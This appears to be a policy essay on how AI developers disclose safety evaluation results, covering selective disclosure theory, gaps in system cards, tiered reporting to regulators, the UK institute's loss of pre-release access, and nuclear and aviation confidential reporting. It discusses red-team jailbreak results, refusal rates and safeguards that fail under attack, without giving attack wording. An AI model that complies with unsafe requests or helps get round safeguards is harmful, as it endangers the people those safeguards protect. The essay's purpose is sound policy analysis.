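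Developers with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the untested. The silent group consists of 50 untested developers who average 3, ten developers with a 1 and ten with a 2. Their average is (150 + 10 + 20) ÷ 70, or about 2.57. Developers with a 3 still publish because their score is better than that average, but those with a 2 stay silent, so unravelling stops.

Readers in this example correctly estimate 2.57 for a silent developer, but they can't tell the 20 that are hiding something from the 50 that are not. The 20 have an average result of 1.5, so they gain more than a point by saying nothing. Readers mark the other 50 developers' models down from 3 to 2.57 because of results that other companies withheld.

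Developers hide fewer results when untested models are less common. If only ten developers in 100 had no result, readers would rate a silent developer at about 1.71, so developers with a 2 would publish and only those with a 1 would hide. Readers would learn even more if they knew which developers had run the test, even without seeing the results. The 20 developers hiding results could no longer pass as untested, and readers could infer their results from their silence, as before. A list of the tests a company has run, without the results, could therefore be quite useful to the public while giving an attacker little help.

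Publishing can also have drawbacks whatever the result, and the usual worries are misuse and the exposure of trade secrets. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing 0.6 points, and readers rate a silent developer at 1.5, then a developer that scored 2 has no reason to publish, because it would gain only 0.5 points. Readers then can't be sure whether a silent developer's result was the worst or merely poor.

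Both explanations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested that assumption in a laboratory game much like the first example. The sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Players also reported what they expected the other side to do.

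Receivers knew that every sender had a number, so silence could not mean that a sender had nothing to report. Theory predicts that a receiver who hears nothing will guess 1. In the experiment, senders did reveal favourable numbers and withhold unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were correct.

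A hypothetical receiver this credulous might guess 2.5 whenever a sender stays silent. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then do best to say nothing, so the true average behind the silence would be 1.5 and the receiver would overestimate by a full point. In the example with untested developers, a similar estimate of 2.57 was correct.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when players were not repeatedly told how far off their guesses had been. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, because a result that a developer withholds may never come out. A laboratory game is a long way from the market for AI models, where journalists and corporate buyers read disclosures for a living. But the players knew that a number existed and what range it could fall in, while readers of a system card often know neither, so there is no strong reason to expect them to do better. A VoxEU column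 about the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what non-disclosure means. A standard form could help, since a blank next to "failure rate" is much easier to notice than an omission from prose.

### What developers publish

If unravelling worked, developers would already be publishing nearly all their results. Bowen and colleagues examined what leading developers had reported by early 2025 about two versions of their models. The "pre-mitigation" version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so tests of it estimate the harm someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. The "post-mitigation" version, which customers normally use, has safeguards, and tests of it show how well they work.

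Results from tests with safeguards and tests without them can each mislead without the other. Tests with safeguards in place can make a model look safer than it is, but they can also make it look more dangerous, because a model that often complies with dangerous requests does little harm if its answers are useless. A failure rate of 3 in 10 would justify holding back a model that gives useful answers to such requests, but would only be a warning about the next version of a model that doesn't.

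Only one of the developers they examined had reported both in any detail:

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported, with figures and methods | Reported, with figures and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported as thresholds crossed or not, for a "low-refusal" version it did not define precisely | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported that refusals had increased, without giving rates |
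| Meta, Llama 3.1 (chemical, biological and similar risks) | One sentence, unclear which version it covers | One sentence, unclear which version it covers |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | Not reported | Brief results on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Google's omission mattered because customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 (train it further) on data they chose, which made its safeguards easy to remove. The omitted results described roughly the model that such a customer could end up with.

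To show what a reader gains from having both results, Bowen and colleagues tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that models almost never refused them. To test the safeguards, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a screening model classed as unsafe. A report on knowledge alone would have made OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, since both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, and o1 with only 10–15%.

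Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 55% and 45% on knowledge, and complied as rarely as o1. Whether that makes them safe depends on how much knowledge is considered acceptable. With a limit of 60%, o1 might be fit for release behind an interface but not for download, while Claude and Gemini might be fit for either. With a limit of 80%, all four models pass, and GPT-4o's weak refusals become a problem for its successors. Bowen and colleagues present these as illustrations, not verdicts on the models. The sample of 39 requests is small, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is too wide to be luck. The 95% Wilson interval for a compliance rate of one half on 39 requests is about 35% to 65%, while for five compliant answers out of 39 it is about 6% to 27%.

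Some developers would answer that they need only one good argument for safety. If a model lacks dangerous abilities, its refusals hardly matter, and if it reliably refuses harmful requests, its abilities may not matter. Bowen and colleagues accept that one such argument can justify a release, but think evaluations should also help people plan. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. This is a fair answer for governments and researchers, but a less persuasive reason to burden a small developer whose models are nowhere near dangerous.

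All of these models are now old, and reporting has changed since. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) is a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In December 2025 its expert reviewers still found that disclosures did not adequately address key categories of risk and that the outside reviewers developers used were not truly independent. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

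*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the written safety policies of 12 companies, rather than their actual disclosures, against 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries to the public as well as disclosures to government, its board and its staff. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform government in some cases but did not commit to publishing results.

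One criterion was whether a company commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All 12 companies scored 0%. A zero means that the policy does not mention the matter, so this is not evidence that any company has suppressed a report. But an evaluator with an unwelcome result could not cite a promise in any of these policies. This is probably the most worrying score in the study for people who favour publication, because a developer that can block outside reports can withhold other people's unflattering findings as well as its own.

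The researchers scored only the policies, and companies' practice can be better or worse. Google DeepMind publishes model cards that its policy does not promise, while xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its policy to share evaluation results. Some scores are out of date, since Anthropic replaced the scored version of its policy in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI helped one of the 12 companies, the Emirati company G42, write its policy, though G42 scored zero on suppression, as did all the others.

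The largest count of how often developers publish safety results concerns China. In October 2026 Reuters reported a study by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to 31 of them, or 3.6% (*China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, carried by The Indian Express). Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a result available at or before launch. The other 22 results came too late for anyone deciding on launch day whether to adopt the model. For 813 releases the firm found no safety disclosure of any kind.

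Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes most of SemiAnalysis's method. SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models. It counted figures and substantive conclusions about matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had evaluated its model. It did not apply a main model's results to that model's other sizes and versions.

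This last rule lowers the percentage. A company that releases one model in eight sizes and tests only the largest is counted as testing one release in eight, though a reader could learn something about the other seven from that test. Because companies also differ in how they name and divide their models, SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them on safety. The count also goes back to 2021, so it includes many models much weaker than today's. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, which is a more telling finding because it does not depend on how one counts sizes.

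SemiAnalysis also noted that it measured publication, not testing, so companies may have tested any of the 813 models in private. Readers of Chinese model cards are thus in much the position Dye described, unable to tell developers with bad results from those with none. There is evidence that relevant results exist. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a research institute with links to the Chinese state, which found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results. In July 2025, for instance, it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Bowen and colleagues note that the British institute likewise published findings on four leading models without naming them. Anonymous results can show that an industry has a problem, but they do not help customers choose between models or put pressure on the company with the worst one.

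The study had no comparable figures for American developers, so it cannot show that Chinese companies publish less, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued system cards or similar reports for some major launches. The rules differ too. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of frontier models to assess or publish risks from a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute judged that domestic regulation holds Chinese companies to a stronger baseline than Western ones in some other areas, such as incident reporting and content labels.

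### Easy tests and candid firms

The record so far suggests that voluntary publication leaves large gaps. More publication would not necessarily narrow them in a useful way, because a developer that expects the public to see its results can choose tests that it will pass.

A second developer with the same kind of classifier as the one in the invented case might try ten crude attacks, see them all fail, and publish a failure rate of zero. The first developer used a skilled red team and published 3 in 10. Most readers would conclude that the second product is safer, though the difference may lie entirely in the attackers' skill. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Wilson range for no failures in ten trials still reaches about 28%. The more candid company would lose customers and get the critical headlines, and its managers would learn to spend less on its next red team.

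Compulsory publication can make this worse if it covers only results that exist. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that such a rule can discourage testing. When sellers must reveal whatever they know, buyers can infer that a seller who reveals nothing knows nothing, and they have no reason to penalize that seller. In the earlier example, a developer that never runs the test keeps its rating of 3, so a developer whose engineers suspect that the model would score a 1 or a 2 has a reason not to run it.

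The usual reply is to require all developers to run and report the same tests. Developers then can't gain an advantage by choosing an easier test than their rivals, and a candid developer is no longer alone in showing its failures. If testing is mandatory, a developer that withholds bad results also can't pass for one that hasn't tested its model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* similarly proposes that developers report a model's dangerous abilities without safeguards, its refusals with them, and how hard the safeguards are to get round. Definitions also have to be standard. A version "without safeguards" should answer every request it is able to answer, which would rule out loose terms such as "low-refusal".

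Even with standard tests, people can misread the results. A model's score reflects what testers got it to do, and a cleverer attacker may get it to do more. Bowen and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat dangerous-capability results as lower bounds and leave a margin of safety. Developers who put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities will still look better than they should, unless the standard also prescribes that effort. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues covers much of what readers would need to compare developers' efforts.

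A harder problem with fixing the tests in advance is that developers will prepare for them, so a required test can turn into the easy test it was meant to replace. Regulators could keep some questions private, as ISED proposes, and change them often, but results from different years would then be harder to compare. A standard set also does not cover dangers that nobody had thought of when it was written, and these are the ones a good red team is most likely to find. Developers would still have some reason not to look for them, or not to publish what they found. If developers had to list every safety test run on a model, standard or not, readers could at least see which developers had looked for such dangers.

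Bowen and colleagues ask for less than full publication. At minimum, they want public reports to state whether a model crossed set capability thresholds, without precise scores. They would send dangerous details to government institutes, which would write a public summary. Under that minimum, the developer in the invented case could still share the 3-in-10 figure only with the regulator. Someone who wants the public to judge the safeguard would ask for the rate, the number of trials and a general description of the attackers' skill.

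## The case for giving regulators the full findings and the public a summary

Bowen and colleagues' plan to send dangerous details to government institutes is an example of tiered disclosure, in which a regulator or another vetted body gets the full findings and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Supporters accept that publishing some findings would do harm, but they argue that this is no reason to withhold them from an inspector who must keep them secret. In the invented case, if an official reads the wording of the attack and tells nobody, attackers don't learn it and rivals don't find out how the developer built its classifier.

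The argument for giving only regulators the full findings works when the harm from disclosure depends on who else might read them. Not every reason for withholding findings involves that kind of harm, so the argument has to be tested against each reason.

### Which grounds hold against a regulator

Sharing a trade secret with a regulator does not in itself destroy its value, because the regulator is not a competitor. The US Supreme Court drew much the same distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data. It held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential, but it let the government demand such data as a condition of selling pesticides. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. An official could still leave to work for a rival, and a foreign government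 might pass secrets to its own companies. These risks are reasons to limit access to a developer's training methods, but they barely apply to a failure rate.

The misuse ground for withholding a finding also depends on who reads it. ISED suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to the model's developer or to government institutes, and could share dangerous test questions with vetted recipients who need them. Limiting access to people who need the material matters because any extra copy could be stolen. An official deciding whether three failures in ten trials should delay a release doesn't need the attack's wording, but one who wants to repeat the attack on the newer version does. The misuse ground therefore justifies strict rules on copying and storage, and sometimes showing a passage to only a few specialists, but not keeping it from the regulator altogether.

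Legal privilege is a harder problem because giving a document to a regulator can itself waive the privilege. In most US federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government agency can no longer withhold it from people who are suing the company, even if the agency keeps it confidential. Congress made an exception for banks (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)), which can give privileged material to their supervisors and still withhold it from everyone else. An AI law could include a similar exception.

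In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), however, the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. The developer could withhold a memo in which it asks its lawyers whether the 3-in-10 result makes it liable, but it could not withhold the result merely because it appears in the memo.

Classification keeps findings from any official who lacks the right clearance, even one who could be trusted to keep them confidential. A federal regulator can deal with this by having cleared staff. But a state agency depends on the federal government to clear its officials, and a foreign regulator needs the classifying government's consent, so classification can still prevent both from seeing the findings.

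A confidentiality agreement normally doesn't prevent disclosure that the law requires, though California made an exception for some federal contracts. If the regulator can only request the finding, a developer that provides it may breach its agreement with the contractor who devised the attack. A legal power to demand the finding would therefore protect developers that are willing to share it, in addition to compelling those that are reluctant.

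### Degrees of access

"Full findings" could mean the developer's internal report or anything an official chooses to look for. The table shows what five degrees of access would mean in the invented case.

| Access | What the official can learn | What the official may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | One safeguard has a "partial weakness" | The failure rate, the number of trials and the dissent |
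| Documents on request | The 3-in-10 figure, the two-day limit, the older model version and the dissent | Reports that the official does not know to ask for, and mistakes in grading |
| Raw results | The ten transcripts, including any half-answer that the red team counted as a success for the safeguard | Attacks that the red team never tried |
| The right to run tests | How the release version stands up to more attacks, and to different ones | How the company uses the model internally, and why managers approved its release |
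| A permanent presence on site | Disagreements among staff while the decision is still open | Whatever staff keep out of the inspector's sight |

The right to run tests makes the largest difference to the figure itself. If officials ran 100 trials and the safeguard failed in 30 of them, the Wilson range would narrow from 11–60% to 22–40%. Officials could also find faults the developer had missed. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, including "universal jailbreaks" that work across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

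An agency can have one degree of access in the table without having those above it. For example, a government institute may test a model thoroughly but have no right to read the company's internal documents. It would then know that a safeguard fails but not whether the company's managers knew about the failure.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at commercial nuclear plants. Its rules (10 CFR 50.70) require the operator to give them free office space and, once they have passed the usual security and safety checks, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The commission publishes most inspection reports but withholds the details of security weaknesses, which is close to what supporters of tiered disclosure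 want for AI.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assigns resident teams to the largest ones. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, its examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The public learns much less than it does from nuclear inspections, because examination reports and ratings are secret and a bank may not publish its own report or rating.

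The Federal Meat Inspection Act allows Department of Agriculture inspectors to enter every part of a slaughterhouse at any time, whether or not it is operating. They examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses after, and the plant can't sell the meat without their mark. If the department withdraws its inspectors, production has to stop.

Giving AI regulators the slaughterhouse inspector's power would be the most drastic of the three options, because no developer could release a model until an official had approved it. The bank examiner's job is perhaps the closest match, since most of the evidence about an AI model is in documents, computer records and what staff know. An examiner at an AI company could ask the red-team member who dissented to explain why that same afternoon. A resident inspector could also read the wording of the attack on the company's own computers, without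 creating another copy that could be stolen.

An inspector who works alongside the same people for years can become reluctant to report them, so the nuclear commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one site. These industries' records provide some evidence of whether inspectors with this much access use it well.

### Proposals for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme that gave governments the most information and the general public no direct role. Only government bodies would learn about a developer's current and upcoming training runs. Safety evaluation results, including those from red teams, would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. The contribution requirement was meant to reward companies for joining and stop others from benefiting for free.

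In the invented case, rivals in the scheme would therefore learn that the safeguard had failed. That could help them fix the same fault, but most companies would define commercial secrecy more broadly than the paper does. Kolt and colleagues also admitted that their categories overlap. A training technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. The lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, which the scheme would cover, so the proposal comes partly from inside a company that could lose something by sharing. When the paper appeared, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report red-team results to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

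ISED's guidance, part of a series by a network of government institutes, is written for evaluators and is not binding. It treats openness as the default and asks evaluators to decide deliberately what to withhold from each audience. The developer may need more detail than a government because the developer has to fix the fault. The public should still get enough to assess the result. For example, an evaluator that can't release a set of questions about weapons can explain how it built and checked the set, and perhaps include harmless invented examples. Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, since readers who can't see the evidence have more need to know who is vouching for it.

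Under this guidance, the public version of the invented finding could include the 3-in-10 figure, the confidence interval and a general description of the attack. A developer that published only "performed robustly in most adversarial tests" would fall well short of the guidance. Tiered disclosure can include a specific public tier, although companies and legislators have often settled for a vague one.

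*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, published in April 2026, applies the same division to models that companies use for their own research and engineering. Outsiders can't test these models in the way they test a product on sale. The paper proposes a report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. If a company will not answer every question on the paper's list, it should give priority to four:

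- which worrying behaviours it monitors in its models, and how it plans to respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. The paper responds to each of the usual objections. A company worried about revealing its strategy could tell regulators how its models are related and publish that information after a short delay. It could report, in simplified form, the share of its computing power devoted to internal use. It could send security-critical documents through the encrypted systems that auditors already use.

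Confidential reporting can protect a company's reputation with the public, but it can't stop a regulator from concluding that the company's practices are poor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* offers no remedy for this risk and accepts it so that weaknesses can be found early. That is the right choice, because a regulator that never saw unflattering results would have little to act on.

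The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, companies would decide what goes into the public report and what goes into the private one. Regulators would also struggle to verify a report without access to the models and systems it describes. That requires one of the higher degrees of access, which a developer can refuse unless the law gives officials a right to it.

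### The UK institute's loss of access

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many of the most capable models before release, but only because their developers agreed. Early on, Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was worried by accounts that the institute could not get some of the models that companies had promised in November 2023 to let it test. In its reply, the government promised to give the institute a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

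No such law was in place on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had let similar American bodies test the model but declined to give it to the UK institute, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

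Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explains in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the models' makers are "American companies" and that the same policy applies to every new frontier model. The institute had nonetheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

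LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the American request also explains the Mythos decision, while Business Standard says that Anthropic gave no explanation. The institute had no legal remedy, whatever the reason for the decision.

The institute regained access as informally as it had lost it. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US had dropped the request, and LBC credits lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day, Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A model can spread widely in the weeks that the interruption lasted, and a test after release comes too late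 to inform the decision to release it.

The government then sought a limited legal power, tabling an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the amendment and reads it much more broadly. She says it would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world if those companies counted as critical suppliers to, say, a British energy firm.

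A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The committee wants a new law and a regulator separate from the institute. This regulator could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

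Even with a statute, Britain might not have obtained access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament can make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but Anthropic wasn't offering this one outside the United States. If Washington had turned its request into a legal prohibition, the company would probably have obeyed its own government. Strict conditions could also lead developers to release models later in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK delays happened without a frontier AI law, so the figures don't show how much delay an access power would add. Such a power would be most useful for models that companies want to sell in Britain, because they would lose customers by refusing access.

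### Expertise, leaks, enforcement and trust

Kolt and colleagues say that any government body receiving this information needs secure systems, staff who can understand the findings, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. They admit that governments will need time and talent to meet these requirements.

Regulators' most immediate shortage is expertise. An official who receives thousands of transcripts but has no time to read them may know less than one with a good summary. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) notes that Britain's first factory inspectorate, created in 1833, had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concedes that this was too few, but says it established that the state must protect people harmed by new technology. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts,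 and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for it. Few other governments have anything comparable. But withholding the findings until officials become experts would keep them from becoming experts, because they learn largely by studying real results. A regulator with a small staff could begin by requesting documents as needed and ask a specialist institute to examine the raw results.

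Leaks are a stronger objection to sharing widely than to sharing with one regulator. Suppose that each organisation holding the wording of an attack has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, independently of the others. If the developer and one regulator hold copies, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 4%. If the developer shares it with 11 government institutes instead, the chance rises to about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). The 2% is invented, and the real figure for a government could be much higher. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Having one lead regulator read the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises would avoid much of the added risk. Summaries of failure rates can circulate more freely.

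Developers may also fear that a regulator will use their findings to punish them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, and a regulator eager to impose fines could have the same effect even if the findings stay private. If the regulator promised never to act on the findings, developers would lose that fear, but there would be little reason to share the findings. A better rule would excuse developers for weaknesses that they find, report and repair promptly, penalise concealment, and still let the regulator delay a dangerous release. Mandatory tests would also help.

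The most difficult objection is that the public has to take the regulator's word. Instead of trusting a developer's summary, people have to trust an official who has read more but can't share it. This is some improvement, because the official has no product to sell and may have the power to act. But a government that is courting AI investment, or buying the same models for its army, has its own reasons to play down a bad result. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that Narayan's October plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. A public assurance that "the government has tested this model" could then raise trust without making that trust any more justified.

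A regulator can give people some grounds for trust without publishing dangerous details. It could list the documents it read and the tests it ran, name any it was refused, and state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It could also be required to approve the public summary. An official who had read the report with the 3-in-10 figure would then have to reject the phrase "performed robustly in most adversarial tests" or share the blame for it if the figure became public.

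## The case for keeping findings confidential

People who run confidential safety systems doubt that staff will write the same report when they know an official will read it. A rule that officials must see the full report depends on staff doing so. In the invented case, the red team wrote that it did not think the safeguard was adequate on its own. If staff had expected that sentence to reach a regulator, a newspaper or a jury, they might have left it out, or tried weaker attacks and found no problem to report.

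According to the candour argument, people report faults more freely when nobody can use the reports against them. Unlike most arguments for confidentiality, it can support withholding findings from regulators as well as from the public. The American nuclear and aviation industries have built safety systems on this principle.

### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, when a presidential commission urged the industry to police its own standards. INPO has no legal authority, but it sends teams to evaluate each plant against standards stricter than the law requires, and scores the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. According to INPO's part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it can also monitor a weak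 plant more closely and require it to improve. If a utility doesn't comply, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive or board.

INPO also collects fault reports from all its members. In the early 1980s, American plants produced several thousand event reports a year, and the NRC considered screening them too expensive for any one utility. INPO screens reports centrally and circulates the lessons on a members-only website. Members must act on the recommendations in INPO's two most serious grades of report, and its evaluation teams check whether they have.

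Few outsiders see INPO's evaluation reports. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO sent them to member utilities and to one insurer that the utilities sponsored. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read each report on their plant, compare it with their own findings and check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem. But they could not keep the report, copy it or base regulatory action on it. The NRC first required inspectors to read the reports only in August 1990, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports.

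The ban on copying exists because a copy that an inspector makes becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act (NRC, *Inspection Documents and Records*, 2026). The NRC tells inspectors to read confidential material, such as third-party accreditation reports, on the plant's property and generally not to reproduce it. They can then learn what a report contains without the NRC holding a document that anyone could request. INPO shares some performance data with the NRC but has been stricter about its pooled event reports. Replying to a records request, the NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to the operating-experience reports on INPO's network.

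INPO officials defended this secrecy to GAO. They expected that a utility that had to answer to the public would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements, and that its staff would tell reviewers less. The courts accepted a similar argument in *Critical Mass*, a case about INPO's reports.

The evidence that the system makes plants safer is suggestive but weak. INPO credits the industry with "substantial, quantifiable, and sustained improvements" since its founding, but it is judging its own work. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no comparable group of American plants outside INPO, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the new rules.

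One well-known case suggests that private pressure has limits. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) recounts how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. After this public action, INPO wrote bluntly to the owner about its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

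Confidentiality also kept some information from the public. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case, the NRC was drafting a notice about badly set relief valves at three plants and dropped it when INPO's warning came out. The public could still read the utilities' own event reports, but not the NRC's view that the fault might affect other plants. The loss was small, since the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, but GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had circulated.

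The same industry also has peer reviews whose results are published. Teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency's member states review some American plants, and NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) offers plants that take part a one-time cut of 25% or 50% in certain inspections. NRC staff should ensure that the report is public, but they do not observe the team's work or its discussions with the plant. Reviewers and plant staff can thus speak privately even though the conclusions are published. These reviews show that some utilities will accept publication in return for a modest reward, but because plants volunteer for them, they don't prove that INPO could publish its reports without losing candour.

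### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and identifying details before passing on what it learns. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

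The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots with a recent violation on their record cannot get the waiver of penalties. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. It publishes many of the other reports, without names, in a searchable database and explains selected ones in a monthly newsletter. Anyone can read a pilot's own account of a near miss, often without learning which airline was involved.

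Airlines also run their own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually a union reviews what employees report. The FAA generally doesn't punish employees whose reports the committee accepts, but the schemes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, falsification and intentional disregard for safety. Federal rules (14 CFR Part 193) protect the reports from release under the Freedom of Information Act, so the public sees much less of them than of NASA's reports.

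Both of these protect individuals. The closest match for an AI developer is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, under which an airline can avoid a fine if it reports and repairs its own violation. Southwest Airlines used the programme in 2007 to report that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in 46 aircraft. The rules required it to ground them, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The public learned of this after FAA inspectors told Congress. Protecting companies that report their own violations is useful only if the regulator still makes them fix the fault.

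NASA receives roughly 100,000 confidential aviation safety reports a year, many of them from people describing their own errors. This is better evidence that confidentiality encourages candour than anything from INPO, although nobody knows how many people would have reported without protection. It is harder to show that the reports have made flying safer. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance systems and better engines were introduced over the same period.

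### Whether the same conditions hold in AI

In nuclear power and aviation, confidential reporting supplements strong public oversight. The NRC carries out a minimum programme of inspections at every operating reactor and normally posts at least two resident inspectors at each site. It can shut a plant without relying on INPO's findings. The FAA can ground aircraft, and a separate federal board investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions.

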